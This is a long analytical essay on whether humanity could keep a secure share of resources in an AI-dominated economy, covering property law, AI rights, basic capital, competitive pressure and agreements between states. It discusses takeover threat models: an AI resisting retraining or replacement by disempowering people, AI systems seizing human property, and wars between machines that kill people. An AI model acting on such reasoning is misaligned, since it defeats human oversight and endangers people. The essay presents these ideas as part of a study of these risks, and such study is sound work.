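Humans and wildlife need much of the same land, and people have nowhere else to farm. Machines could work in space, so AI systems could protect Earth more easily than people can. But they would also have less practical need to do it. More than half of world output depends moderately or highly on nature, according to Quartz, which gives people selfish reasons to protect it, whereas a factory in orbit needs neither pollination nor clean rivers.

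Humans would also want much more from their protectors than a species needs to survive. Conservationists consider the Iberian lynx a success because its numbers have risen from a few hundred to a few thousand. An AI that applied the same standard to humanity might keep 10,000 people, who could live decently on about 5 megawatts, roughly the average output of one large offshore wind turbine. That would save the species but only one in every 800,000 people alive today. Even if the AI kept everyone, people would still want to choose their own leaders, raise their children as they saw fit and be free to leave any land set aside for them.

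## Whether property rights and law would protect the human share

If AI systems respected human property and contracts, people could live on savings and rents even if the systems did not care about them. Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that relying on property and contract law is more promising than trying to give machines human values.

### Hanson's case for a shared law

That year Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop thought it very important that robots have the right values. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that both groups had missed the main point. He wrote that someone who had to move to another country would look for useful trading partners, cheap goods and protection from thieves, and would hardly care how the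 inhabitants answered a survey about their values.

Hanson wrote that as long as robots are about as capable as people, people should want robots that obey the law and make productive partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, he argued, people will have little to sell and, like retirees choosing where to settle, will mostly need their property to be safe. He expected their "retirement income" to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in such a rich universe.

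Hanson's condition is that robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. On that basis, he advised in 2010 that we share institutions with robots and play down the distinction between them and us. *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, explains why a shared law might hold. Hanson wants courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts so consistently that they become a deep part of legal practice. A younger generation that broke its contracts with the old would then have to fear that the other contracts its own economy depended on would break down too.

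Hanson was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who ideally wanted people to be able to prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would always have benign values. Hanson thinks even attempting this would take strict control over every later generation, whereas people have often paid the young to keep promises to the old.

A small human share makes Hanson's deterrent stronger. Suppose people own one millionth of all wealth and many AI systems own the rest. Seizing human property would make the AI systems richer by one part in a million. If the seizure raised each system's chance of later losing its own property by more than one in a million, it would lose more on average than it gained. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that violent expropriation is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next.

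But people would start out owning nearly everything. If they still owned half of all wealth, seizing it would double the AI systems' wealth, and only a risk above 50 percent would deter them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Dos Capital* that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their property while everyone else's remained safe. Human property would therefore be in most danger if people lost power before they lost most of their share of the wealth.

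### Whether anyone could single out human property

Hanson's deterrent works only if AI systems think that a seizure of human property might spread to their own. A rule that cancels only the claims of biological humans would be easy to write and would not threaten any AI system, which is why Hanson wants to play down the difference between people and AI systems. If both held shares in the same funds under identical contracts, nobody could take the human shares without interfering with contracts that AI systems also used.

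The historical evidence is mixed on whether the damage to trade would be enough to stop a seizure. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans once the Inquisition had imprisoned a debtor, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. Contract practice broke down, as Hanson would predict, but the Inquisition kept the money and used it to find more victims, while the rest of the country bore most of the damage.

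The deterrent also requires many AI owners with separate interests. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of one system with identical goals might coordinate so well that they act as a single decision-maker. If one such system owned nearly everything, it would have few contracts with others for a seizure to undermine.

Even separate AI systems might not need courts. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview, Salib says that reputation can replace law in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He thinks a complex economy is harder to build that way, because strangers need a way to make binding commitments. But AI systems that could inspect one another's code might be able to make such commitments without courts, and could then cheat people without alarming the AI systems they trade with.

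Equal treatment under one law could also be fatal to people, because their needs differ from those of machines. A reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers on Overcoming Bias imagines 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize everyone already alive who needed oxygen, but newcomers would have to buy it at the market price. Ten billion people would together have only one vote in 10,000. Nobody owns the air, so the AI systems would not be taking anyone's property. Property rights would therefore leave much of the human habitat unprotected unless people also held title to the air and sunlight or had a constitutional right that a majority could not remove.

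### Giving AI systems rights of their own

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose this to protect people, and their case does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. If the system's goals match the company's by 40 percent, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one that matches by 80 percent, which would be worth much more. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. Because the state would help the company, the system also has a reason to disempower people in general. The article illustrates this conflict with invented payoffs.

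| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People ignore AI systems** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

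A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would not prevent an attack, because no court would be left to punish a successful one. Giving AI systems a legal right not to be shut down would not help much either, because people would lose whatever the systems gained, and the systems would expect people to withdraw the right later. But courts can enforce an ordinary trade, such as computing time for a vaccine, and both sides gain from it.

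Trade can also continue, whereas an attack ends the game. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, both have earned 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. This is true only if the traders are patient enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less to a trader than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the attack. For trade to be worth more, the discount has to stay below 0.06 percent per exchange. That allows an annual discount of about 20 percent if the two sides trade every day, but only 0.06 percent if they trade once a year.

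Each side must also expect the other to trade. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 in total, a side does better by trading when it sees more than a 1 in 6 chance that the other will trade too. If trade is worth only 5,001, that side must be 99.9 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AI systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin in both directions. People can control much weaker systems without it, and a much stronger system could win a war against them with almost no losses. The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable, but they add that this depends on which resource is scarce. An AI short of chips might pay people in energy to maintain its servers, since people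 don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would gain more by seizing the power supply and letting people "starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is weakest for the retirees Hanson has in mind, who own things but produce nothing. Hanson's deterrent could still protect them, because it relies on the contracts AI systems have with each other. The destruction a war would cause might protect them too. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40 percent. An AI that was 99 percent sure of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of everything would expect to end up with about 98 percent. It would do better to leave people anything up to about 2 percent than to fight, and 2 percent is far more than a tiny human share. But the AI could repeat this calculation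 every year as it grew stronger.

Rights could also help AI systems grow stronger, so Salib and Goldstein would not grant them rights to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They also argue that an AI system that owns property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems may own capital and are the best investors, they will end up with nearly all of it even if nobody steals anything, and fines would not prevent that.

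*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a dual economy in which people and AI systems both accumulate machines and the human share gradually vanishes. If people start with 99 percent of all capital, and their capital grows by 5 percent a year while AI-owned capital grows by 30 percent, they own 1 percent of the total after 43 years. They are about eight times richer than before but have lost relative power, without anyone breaking a law. The paper also warns that people and AI systems might later fight over land, energy or minerals, and that capable AI systems might then disregard human property.

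### States that no longer need their citizens

States run the courts and police, so human property is safe only as long as states protect it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because the states needed them. Freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth while growth depended on human work. Once machines do the work, a state can be rich and well armed without educating its people or giving them a vote.

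He expects citizens to become more troublesome at the same time. If people's only income is a payment from the state, the one way to get ahead is to campaign for more money for their own group. Many would become full-time activists, and governments that reduced their influence might run more smoothly than those that didn't. Citizens would also find it harder to stop a coup, because someone who controlled a robot army would not need to persuade soldiers to obey, as a would-be dictator must today.

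People often own property without having political power. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, and that few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless. A government that taxed them that heavily would lose the benefits of their trade and work. Retired humans in an AI economy would bring no such benefits, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that their property would be protected.

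Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that a group can have power because others need its work or because it can do great damage, and that people may keep the second kind of power after losing the first. They compare widely shared power to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now takes deliberate exercise. They think a society could, with some imagination, keep real power widely shared without needing anyone's labor.

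A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so a state would worry about them less as machines took over its work. If such threats did work, the state would have a reason to keep its population small and confined. This is a convincing objection to relying on violence, but it leaves open whether citizens could secure their position through constitutions and control of the army while the state still needs them.

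### Four kinds of claim

Even if states protect property, people could own assets that gain little from an AI economy's growth. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs. It still missed most of the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

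The example of the aristocrats is not very alarming, because a family with a country estate was not destitute. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against humans collecting "some small rent forever". A small rent may be enough to support the optimists' position, provided that it keeps up with the cost of what people have to buy.

People might hold a claim to a fixed sum of money, a percentage of output, a guaranteed basket of goods, or land and energy themselves. A household might receive $40,000 a year, pay $8,000 in rent for the land under its home, and spend the other $32,000 on the building and everything else. If output grew a thousandfold and land rents rose ten-thousandfold because machines competed for the same ground, while other prices stayed the same, the land under the home would cost $80 million a year.

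| Claim | Yearly value after the growth | Does it cover the same home? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $40,000 | No, it covers 0.05 percent of the land rent | Inflation and rising land prices |
| Percentage of output | $40 million | No, it covers half of the land rent | Owners who campaign for a lower percentage |
| Guaranteed basket that includes the home | About $80 million | Yes | A provider that decides the basket is too expensive |
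| Title to the land | $80 million if rented out | Yes | Taxes, seizure or an unwise sale |

The ratio is extreme but not impossible. If land and natural resources began with Trammell's figure of 5 percent of world income, they would end up with 50 percent.

A household with a claim to a fixed percentage of output might not be able to afford the same home, even in an enormously richer economy. If land rents rose ten times as much as output, the claim would cover the old plot only for households that had spent no more than a tenth of their income on land. A household that had spent a fifth could not keep the whole plot. It could still live very well on half the plot, or in an apartment that shares land with others, so a fixed percentage protects comfort better than it protects a particular place.

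The basket protects the home, but its cost rises as the economy grows. If baskets for everyone took 10 percent of output at the beginning, they would take 20 percent once the economy was a thousand times larger, even though people were using no more land than before. A provider might then replace the house with something cheaper and argue that the new basket was just as good.

An owner doesn't have to pay the new rent, but may have to pay property tax. If land sells for 20 times its yearly rent, the plot is now worth $1.6 billion, and a 1 percent tax comes to $16 million a year. The household could raise the money by leasing out a fifth of the plot. If it wanted to use the whole plot itself and its income was only $40,000 a year, it would have to sell, which is the danger Duvenaud saw in such taxes.

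Title to energy works similarly. A household with a permanent right to 10 kilowatts can heat its home and run its appliances whatever the price of power, but it can sell its surplus to buy land only if energy has also become expensive. Title to a home plus a percentage of output seems safest, because the title protects the household from rising rents and the percentage lets it pay the tax.

### Basic income and basic capital

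Growiec and colleagues compare ways of supporting people after AI can do all essential work. In their model, production needs physical capital, such as computers, robots and buildings, and instructions for using it, which either people or AI can supply. Once AI can supply all the instructions, it can spread to every available computer, so instructions stop being scarce and physical capital limits production. The share of income that goes to owners of physical capital then rises toward 100 percent, while the shares for human work and AI software fall toward zero.

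A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could at first raise a lot of money to support people, but the revenue would become negligible as software's share of total income shrank. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor policies that share out the income from computers, robots and other machines.

A universal basic income, an equal, regular payment to everyone, could do this if a tax on capital paid for it. The economists warn that a payment fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, so the law would have to tie it to output or to capital. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grew more slowly.

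Universal basic capital gives each person a right to part of the income from capital, so the payment grows with the capital stock without further legislation. It works only if nobody can sell or accumulate these rights, because otherwise a few buyers would end up with most of them, and people who sold theirs would have no wages to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might even have to limit how fast people spend their assets, so that people don't use up what they and their heirs will live on.

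Basic capital seems safer than a basic income, since politicians would have to take something away from people to cut it. But it is still a percentage claim. The model has no separate land market. If land rents rose ten times as much as output, even a payment tied perfectly to capital would buy only a tenth as much land as before.

Growiec and colleagues also point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems own the machines, because the income goes elsewhere either way. A country with little capital of its own could therefore face the dual-economy problem long before humanity as a whole did, even if people in other countries owned every AI system.

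### Enough in total but not for everyone

The human share could be large enough for everybody and still leave many people with nothing. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Full automation would make incomes depend on wealth, especially the kind that companies own.

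In 2023 the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. If everybody had to live on dividends divided in the same way, the average person in the poorer half would receive 2 percent of the overall average. To give that person the same income as an equal division would, total dividends would have to be 50 times as large. They could grow that much in 15 years if the economy grew by 30 percent a year, but people who own no shares would still receive nothing.

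People who save more could pull further ahead each year, and others could no longer catch up by earning wages. An heir who spent the family fortune could probably never rebuild it. The wealth gap could also widen because rich investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

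Poor countries would also lose their main route to prosperity. For about 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich countries by importing machines that made their workers more productive. Machines that need no workers can go anywhere, so national incomes would roughly reflect how much capital each country had at the start. Some countries could live on natural resources, but foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

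Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from their premises, but lists several they leave unstated. The unstated premises are that humans survive and thrive, that they remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly in a world of far superior minds, and that everybody respects private property indefinitely, even when one person owns a galaxy. Redistribution also requires a human government that can tax the owners.

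Trammell and Patel present their essay as exploring what would follow if capital drove all growth, so the list doesn't refute it. But the list identifies much of what would have to go right before the division of wealth among humans became the main problem. Mowshowitz doubts that property rights would last, and quotes Yudkowsky, who compares them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

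If the unstated premises hold, Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would make everyone rich. He does not mind if other people own galaxies, as long as ordinary people can enjoy their own wealth in peace. But people without capital would have no leverage, so he regards any support they received as charity, whether from a government or a private donor. Hanson's law would not help them, because they would have no property or contracts for it to protect.

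## Whether competition would squeeze out the human share

Even if everybody who controls resources today wants to support people and keeps every promise to do so, people could still lose that support without anyone stealing or breaking a contract. Somebody else could pay nothing, reinvest the savings and grow until those who do pay control only a small share of the economy.

### Firms and nations that carry people

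The critic who doubted Ryan Greenblatt's claim that keeping people alive would be cheap gave an example with two companies. One pays a person $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five automated workers. The other spends the whole $10,000 on ten automated workers. If a person and an automated worker produce the same amount, the first company has the output of six workers and the second has that of ten. Investors prefer the second company, which cuts its prices and takes the first company's customers. It spends its profits on more automated workers until the first company goes bankrupt.

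This is a good argument that companies will stop employing people, and Greenblatt didn't dispute it. But people without jobs can still receive support. If a government taxes both companies' profits at the same rate and shares out the money, neither company gains an advantage over the other, and the person who lost the job may end up better off.

The critic then extended the example to countries. A nation that spends heavily on a basic income might lose out to one that spends everything on power, as the first company did to the second. This version is harder to answer because no world government taxes both nations.

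Greenblatt claimed that if people can get AI systems to do what they want, whoever is in control could keep everyone else alive with little loss of competitiveness. How large the loss is depends on whether the amount paid to support them stays fixed or grows with the economy.

### A fixed bill and a constant fraction

Let *Y* be a payer's yearly output, *B* the human bill it pays, and *g* the rate at which it would grow if it reinvested everything. If the bill is fixed and the payer reinvests all the rest, then

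d*Y*/d*t* = *g*(*Y* − *B*)

The solution is *Y*(*t*) = *B* + (*Y*(0) − *B*) · exp(*gt*). A rival that starts at the same size and pays nothing grows to *Y*(0) · exp(*gt*). Dividing the first by the second gives the payer's relative size:

1 − (*B* / *Y*(0)) · (1 − exp(−*gt*))

Over time, exp(−*gt*) approaches zero and the relative size approaches 1 − *B*/*Y*(0). A payer whose bill starts at 10 percent of output therefore ends up 10 percent smaller than its rival. Most of that gap opens early, while the bill is a noticeable part of the payer's output, and then the gap almost stops growing.

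The loss is also equivalent to a short delay, since the payer eventually follows the same path as its rival. The delay is −ln(1 − *B*/*Y*(0)) / *g* years. The table uses *g* = 0.3, or growth of about 35 percent a year.

| Bill as a share of output at the start | Payer's final size relative to its rival | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 5.4 years |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 2.3 years |
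| 10 percent | 90 percent | 4 months |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 12 days |
| 0.01 percent | 99.99 percent | 3 hours |

The handicap from supporting people depends on when a rival stops paying for their consumption. People now consume about four-fifths of output, so a rival that could stop immediately would end up five times as large as one that kept paying. If it waited until both economies had grown a hundredfold, it would gain less than 1 percent. Greenblatt's claim that the handicap is small therefore holds only if rivals keep paying until their economies are much larger.

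Few rivals could take advantage of the early period, though. A country that still needs its workers can't save four-fifths of its output by letting them starve. The most likely early rival is a cluster of automated factories with no residents to support, and a government would have to leave its profits untaxed.

If the payer instead gives up a constant fraction *s* of its output, it grows at the rate *g*(1 − *s*), and its size relative to its rival after *t* years is exp(−*gst*), which falls toward zero. With *g* = 0.3 and *s* = 10 percent, the payer is 5 percent of its rival's size after 100 years. With *s* = 1 percent, it is 74 percent of its rival's size.

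That result is less alarming than it looks, because exponential growth has to end. Energy use can double only about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's total output, and by then the payer's size relative to its rival is 2<sup>−44*s*</sup>, however fast the economy grew. A payer that gave people 0.01 percent of its output, as in Shulman and Bostrom's split, would still be 99.7 percent of its rival's size. People can therefore have a claim that grows with the economy without ruining the payer, if the percentage is small.

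A few rivals that give people nothing would also take a long time to displace many that give a share of their output. If the ones that give nothing start with 1 percent of the economy and everyone else gives 10 percent of their output, those giving nothing would own about 23 percent of the economy by the time it needs all of the Sun's light. If everyone else gives 1 percent, they would own about 1.4 percent.

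If the bill grows at a rate *h* that is lower than *g*, the payer's relative size settles at 1 − (*B*/*Y*(0)) × *g*/(*g* − *h*). A bill that starts at 10 percent and grows by about 3 percent a year leaves the payer at 89 percent of its rival's size, compared with 90 percent if the bill stayed fixed. But if the bill grows as fast as the economy, for example because people copy themselves without limit, the payer would again keep shrinking relative to its rival.

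These formulas assume that machines can build more machines without running short of workers. In an economy that needs human labor, each extra machine adds less than the one before, and reinvesting less makes a country poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth. In the standard textbook model, a country that reinvests 10 percent less ends up with about 5 percent less output per worker. This may partly explain why countries with large welfare states haven't fallen further behind every decade. Automation would weaken this protection by reducing the need for human labor.

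### When being smaller matters

In the example with a 10 percent fraction, the payer falls to 5 percent of its rival's size, but its own output still grows more than 500 billion-fold over the century. It could pay a fixed bill as easily as ever. Competition can squeeze people out only if the rival uses its greater size to bid up prices, grab resources or fight.

Christiano offers a general reason to think that whoever provides the human share can keep up with competitors. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The humans would have their own AI systems invest, build and defend in the same way, and would differ only in what they finally used the resources for.

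He accepts that people might still lose some influence because they also care about the present. If alien AI systems hold 1 percent of the world's resources and spend all of it on future influence, while humans hold 99 percent and spend a tenth of it that way, the AI systems end up with roughly 10 percent of the influence. He sees this as a one-time loss rather than an endless decline.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objects that even a single loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. That matters greatly to someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well, but much less for human flourishing, since people could lose nine-tenths of an enormous economy and still have far more than they need. Wei Dai also points out that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes may do worse than one that pursues its own goals without interference. Christiano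 agrees that people may make bad choices, for example by handing their resources to an AI that they mistakenly think is a good choice.

A small disadvantage could become a large one if growth speeds up. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson (2025) explores how a single country might come to produce over 99 percent of world output. In his example, an American economy eight times as large as Britain's would stay eight times as large if both grew exponentially at the same rate. But after full automation, the growth rate itself may rise as an economy gets larger, so the leader would pull away.

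Suppose that an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles, and that the payer starts 1 percent smaller than the rival. The payer will be half the rival's size once the rival has grown a hundredfold, and only 9 percent of its size once the rival has grown a thousandfold.

Such acceleration couldn't last, because a rival that had grown a hundredfold would already have to double every 12 weeks. If growth stopped accelerating at Binder's doubling time of 14 months, the payer would settle at about 82 percent of its rival's size. It would be about four months behind throughout, but the same lag leaves a larger gap in size when growth is faster.

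Expansion into space could make a short delay much more harmful. For Davidson, the main uncertainty is whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. If it could, a country that fell slightly behind in the years before expansion might lose access to nearly all of those resources. If countries instead got space resources in proportion to their economic size, expansion could make an existing lead permanent but couldn't create one. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world, but he still finds this "strikingly plausible".

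The research organization RAND describes two views of an early lead in human-level AI. In one, rivals invest and copy until the lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader can use its position to stop them from catching up. If the first view is right, copying would help a payer whose technology was behind. It would help less with the difference in reinvestment, because a payer with exactly the same machines would still buy fewer of them.

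### Keeping AI systems loyal

Checking that AI systems continue to serve people may cost more than feeding and housing those people. A payer that wants its systems to keep serving people has to bear this cost, but a rival that doesn't care can skip the checks.

Greenblatt imagined a race between two AI companies. The first wants only for AI systems descended from its own to gain power, while the second wants its human members to stay in charge. Either could be up to three months ahead of the other, with every lead in that range equally likely, and whoever finishes first wins everything. If making AI systems loyal takes no extra time, the second company wins almost half the time, because feeding its people takes so few resources.

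Suppose instead that the second company has to spend a month on safety work, which succeeds half the time. To win, it now needs a lead of more than a month, which it has with a probability of 2 in 6. Its chance of both winning and keeping control is half of that, or 1 in 6. The safety work has cut its chances to a third of what they were, while the cost of feeding people has barely changed them.

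He thought his disagreement with the critic depended on whether the safety work ends. A month's delay is a one-time loss. But if every new generation of AI systems needs checks that always slow growth by 5 percent, whoever does the checks falls to 22 percent of its rival's size by the time the rival has doubled 44 times.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes responding to the paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason to expect the work of making AI systems trustworthy to end. Once AI systems are trustworthy enough to help, millions of them could work on making their successors more trustworthy, thinking over a hundred times faster than people do. The notes also consider the opposite possibility, that more intelligent systems doing more complicated work are harder to keep loyal, so the work never ends. Nobody has experience with systems that capable, and this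 uncertainty seems to matter more for a payer's survival than any plausible cost of feeding people.

### War between machines

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. During peaceful growth, a delay of a few days makes almost no long-run difference to society as a whole, but it can decide a war. A single party that develops a few days sooner could get a much larger share of everything, and might wreck the human habitat or take people's resources to do so.

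A simple model of battle shows how a trivial amount can become decisive. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when every fighter can fire at any enemy, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies it faces. If side one starts with *m* machines and side two with a smaller number *n*, side one has √(*m*² − *n*²) left when side two has lost all of its own.

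Two sides with 1,000 equally good machines each would destroy one another. But if one side cut off its people's power, it would free 1.6 percent more energy, the share people would use under the heat cap described earlier. If that let it run 16 extra machines, it would win with about 180 left. The same 1.6 percent would hardly matter in peacetime. Real wars also depend on surprise, position and luck, so a commander couldn't count on this result, but one who feared losing might take the energy anyway.

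This threatens people even if both sides like them. Each side might plan to restore its people's power after winning, but the people would be dead by then. Christiano also mentions that weaker AI systems that are still fighting humans may threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano thinks, and end any conflict quickly. A quick victory would remove the pressure of competition, but people would then depend entirely on the winner's goals.

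War could also kill people even if nobody decides that supporting them takes too many resources. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes states that trade less because their robots can make nearly everything at home. With less to lose from war, the states build fleets of drones programmed to strike back when an enemy crosses a set line. Leaders tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers a counterattack, which crosses another line. The drones can keep fighting even while the people who sent them are dying, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

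In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots that outnumber people as customers and voters turn farmland over to solar panels. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years, although no one meant to kill anybody.

These stories are meant to show that such outcomes are possible, and they come with no probabilities. The farming story works only if people have already lost their votes and nearly all their income, because otherwise they could buy food or subsidize it. The drone story requires much less to go wrong first, since people could still own most things and run every government when the shooting started.

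### Why wanting to protect people may not be enough

In Duvenaud's example of monkeys living beside a growing city, the neighbors could destroy the forest even if all of them wanted to keep it. Suppose there are 100 neighbors, each of whom values every plot of forest at 1 and gains 10 by building on a plot. A neighbor who builds on one plot gains 9 overall, while the other 99 lose 1 each. If all 100 neighbors each build on a different plot, each gains 10 but loses 100. A single government that cared equally about all 100 neighbors would protect every plot.

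Competition also makes it hard to protect Earth's climate. A payer can feed people on its own, but it can't keep Earth cool while its rivals heat the planet. If it moves to space early to limit the heat, it falls behind. If machines double half as fast in space, a payer that keeps to the 1 percent heat cap ends up a tenth the size of a rival that builds on Earth until waste heat equals all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Earth still overheats because of the rival's waste heat.

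Limiting heat to preserve the human habitat is therefore a much heavier competitive burden than supplying the 20 terawatts that people now use, even though both look tiny beside the Sun's output. A major power would be foolish to accept such a limit alone. If all the major powers accepted the same limit, none would gain on the others, and each would only be delayed.

Supporting people requires less coordination. A payer that gives people 1 percent of its output while its rivals give nothing falls behind by only about 0.3 percent a year at *g* = 0.3. The most important agreements would therefore be about heat, weapons and claims in space. If those agreements held, a payer could probably support people indefinitely without anyone else's help.

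### Who could agree, and how they would check

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that such agreements will be fairly easy if people have solved how to make AI systems loyal. Few countries lead in AI, and governments can regulate the few companies that matter. The leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. They could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong selfish reasons to listen. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power despite loyal AI at perhaps a tenth of the chance that a few people seize power or that disloyal AI causes a catastrophe.

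They also suggest a fallback for leaders who can't agree. People could wait in bunkers or as stored brain scans while their AI systems compete, then take over the winnings. Christiano assumes a very similar strategy is available. The fallback might preserve a few leaders' claims to resources, but it is a poor way to protect 8 billion people and would do nothing for forests and oceans.

A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve it more than they control it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say over it. Another commenter answered that English kings lost their power through rebellions and threats of violence, rather than by giving it up without noticing. The coauthor's point is still a problem for the optimistic case, because a leader who wants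 to slow down may have a military, a party and shareholders who don't.

Good advice may not be enough either. Duvenaud says in the 80,000 Hours interview that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. His example is a world war that everyone can see approaching, where efforts to avoid it add to the danger.

Checking compliance could be the hardest part of an agreement between countries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this as an objection to its own optimism. Before one country's AI can trust a promise made by another country's AI, it may need to inspect all the code and training data behind that AI. The second country will refuse if it thinks the first country's AI would pass its secrets home, and it can't rule that out without inspecting that AI first. Countries might then be unable to build a shared AI to enforce their agreement, even if all of them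 wanted one.

A promise to keep supporting a country's people is far easier to enforce than a promise to grow slowly. Satellites can measure how much heat a country gives off, and a country that secretly stopped supporting its people would gain so slowly that its rivals would have years to notice. But suppose two countries with equal economies agree to double them once a year, and one doubles every month instead. After three months, its economy would be nearly seven times as large as the other's, so yearly inspections would come much too late.

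Agreements also require rivals who want something an agreement can give them. Two powers that each want to build cities would both be better off if neither wasted resources on an arms race. Duvenaud worries about "locust-like beings" that value growth for its own sake and that he thinks competition favors by default. They would have no reason to accept a limit on growth except fear of being stopped. The other parties would have to prevent them from gaining power, and doing that reliably might require surveillance that people would hate to live under.

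### Whether agreement would come before human influence fades

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud describes a race between improving coordination and declining human influence. People have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating. Better technology may later make coordination much easier, but by then people may have little influence over what the parties agree on. Machines could outcompete humanity before making peace with one another.

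In Wiblin's hopeful version of that technology, rival powers could design a very powerful AI together, inspect it to confirm that its goal really was to enforce their division of resources, and then rely on it even after one of them had become much stronger than the rest. No treaty has ever offered that kind of assurance. Duvenaud has a similar mechanism in mind when he predicts that coordination will improve, but he doubts whether people will still have a say when somebody builds it. If they don't, it could enforce a bad settlement as reliably as a good one.

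*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving much of the work until later, because people who lost influence slowly would have time to understand the problem and powerful AI systems to help them respond. This makes sense for slow problems, such as a 1 percent payment that gradually puts whoever pays it at a disadvantage, but much less sense for a race into space or an automated arms race, where the decisive events might take weeks.

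It helps that supporting people is most expensive at the beginning, while people still vote, command armies and own most of the machines. A handful of governments could agree on limits to waste heat and on shares of the solar system before anyone was able to exceed them, when no government would have to give up anything it already had. Agreement would be harder once one country could reach the asteroids years before the others, because that country would have to give up a real advantage.

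## Whether a comfortable but marginal humanity is a good outcome

Suppose humanity receives permanent support, and a woman named Elena lives on it. She is 240 years old and healthy, and her doctors expect her to live for many more centuries. She has a house by the sea, 10 kilowatts of power, and all the food, travel and medicine she wants. She plays the cello with friends, is helping to raise a great-great-grandson, and votes for the town council that runs the parks and the school. AI systems decide everything beyond the town, including where factories go, what laws govern energy and space, and what to build around other stars. Nobody consults Elena about these decisions, and she couldn't follow the discussions behind them.

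Elena clearly has enough. It is harder to say whether this outcome is good by three other standards: whether anyone has arbitrary power over her, whether she has anything meaningful to do, and how much good the universe contains compared with what it could have.

### What an unearned income does for people

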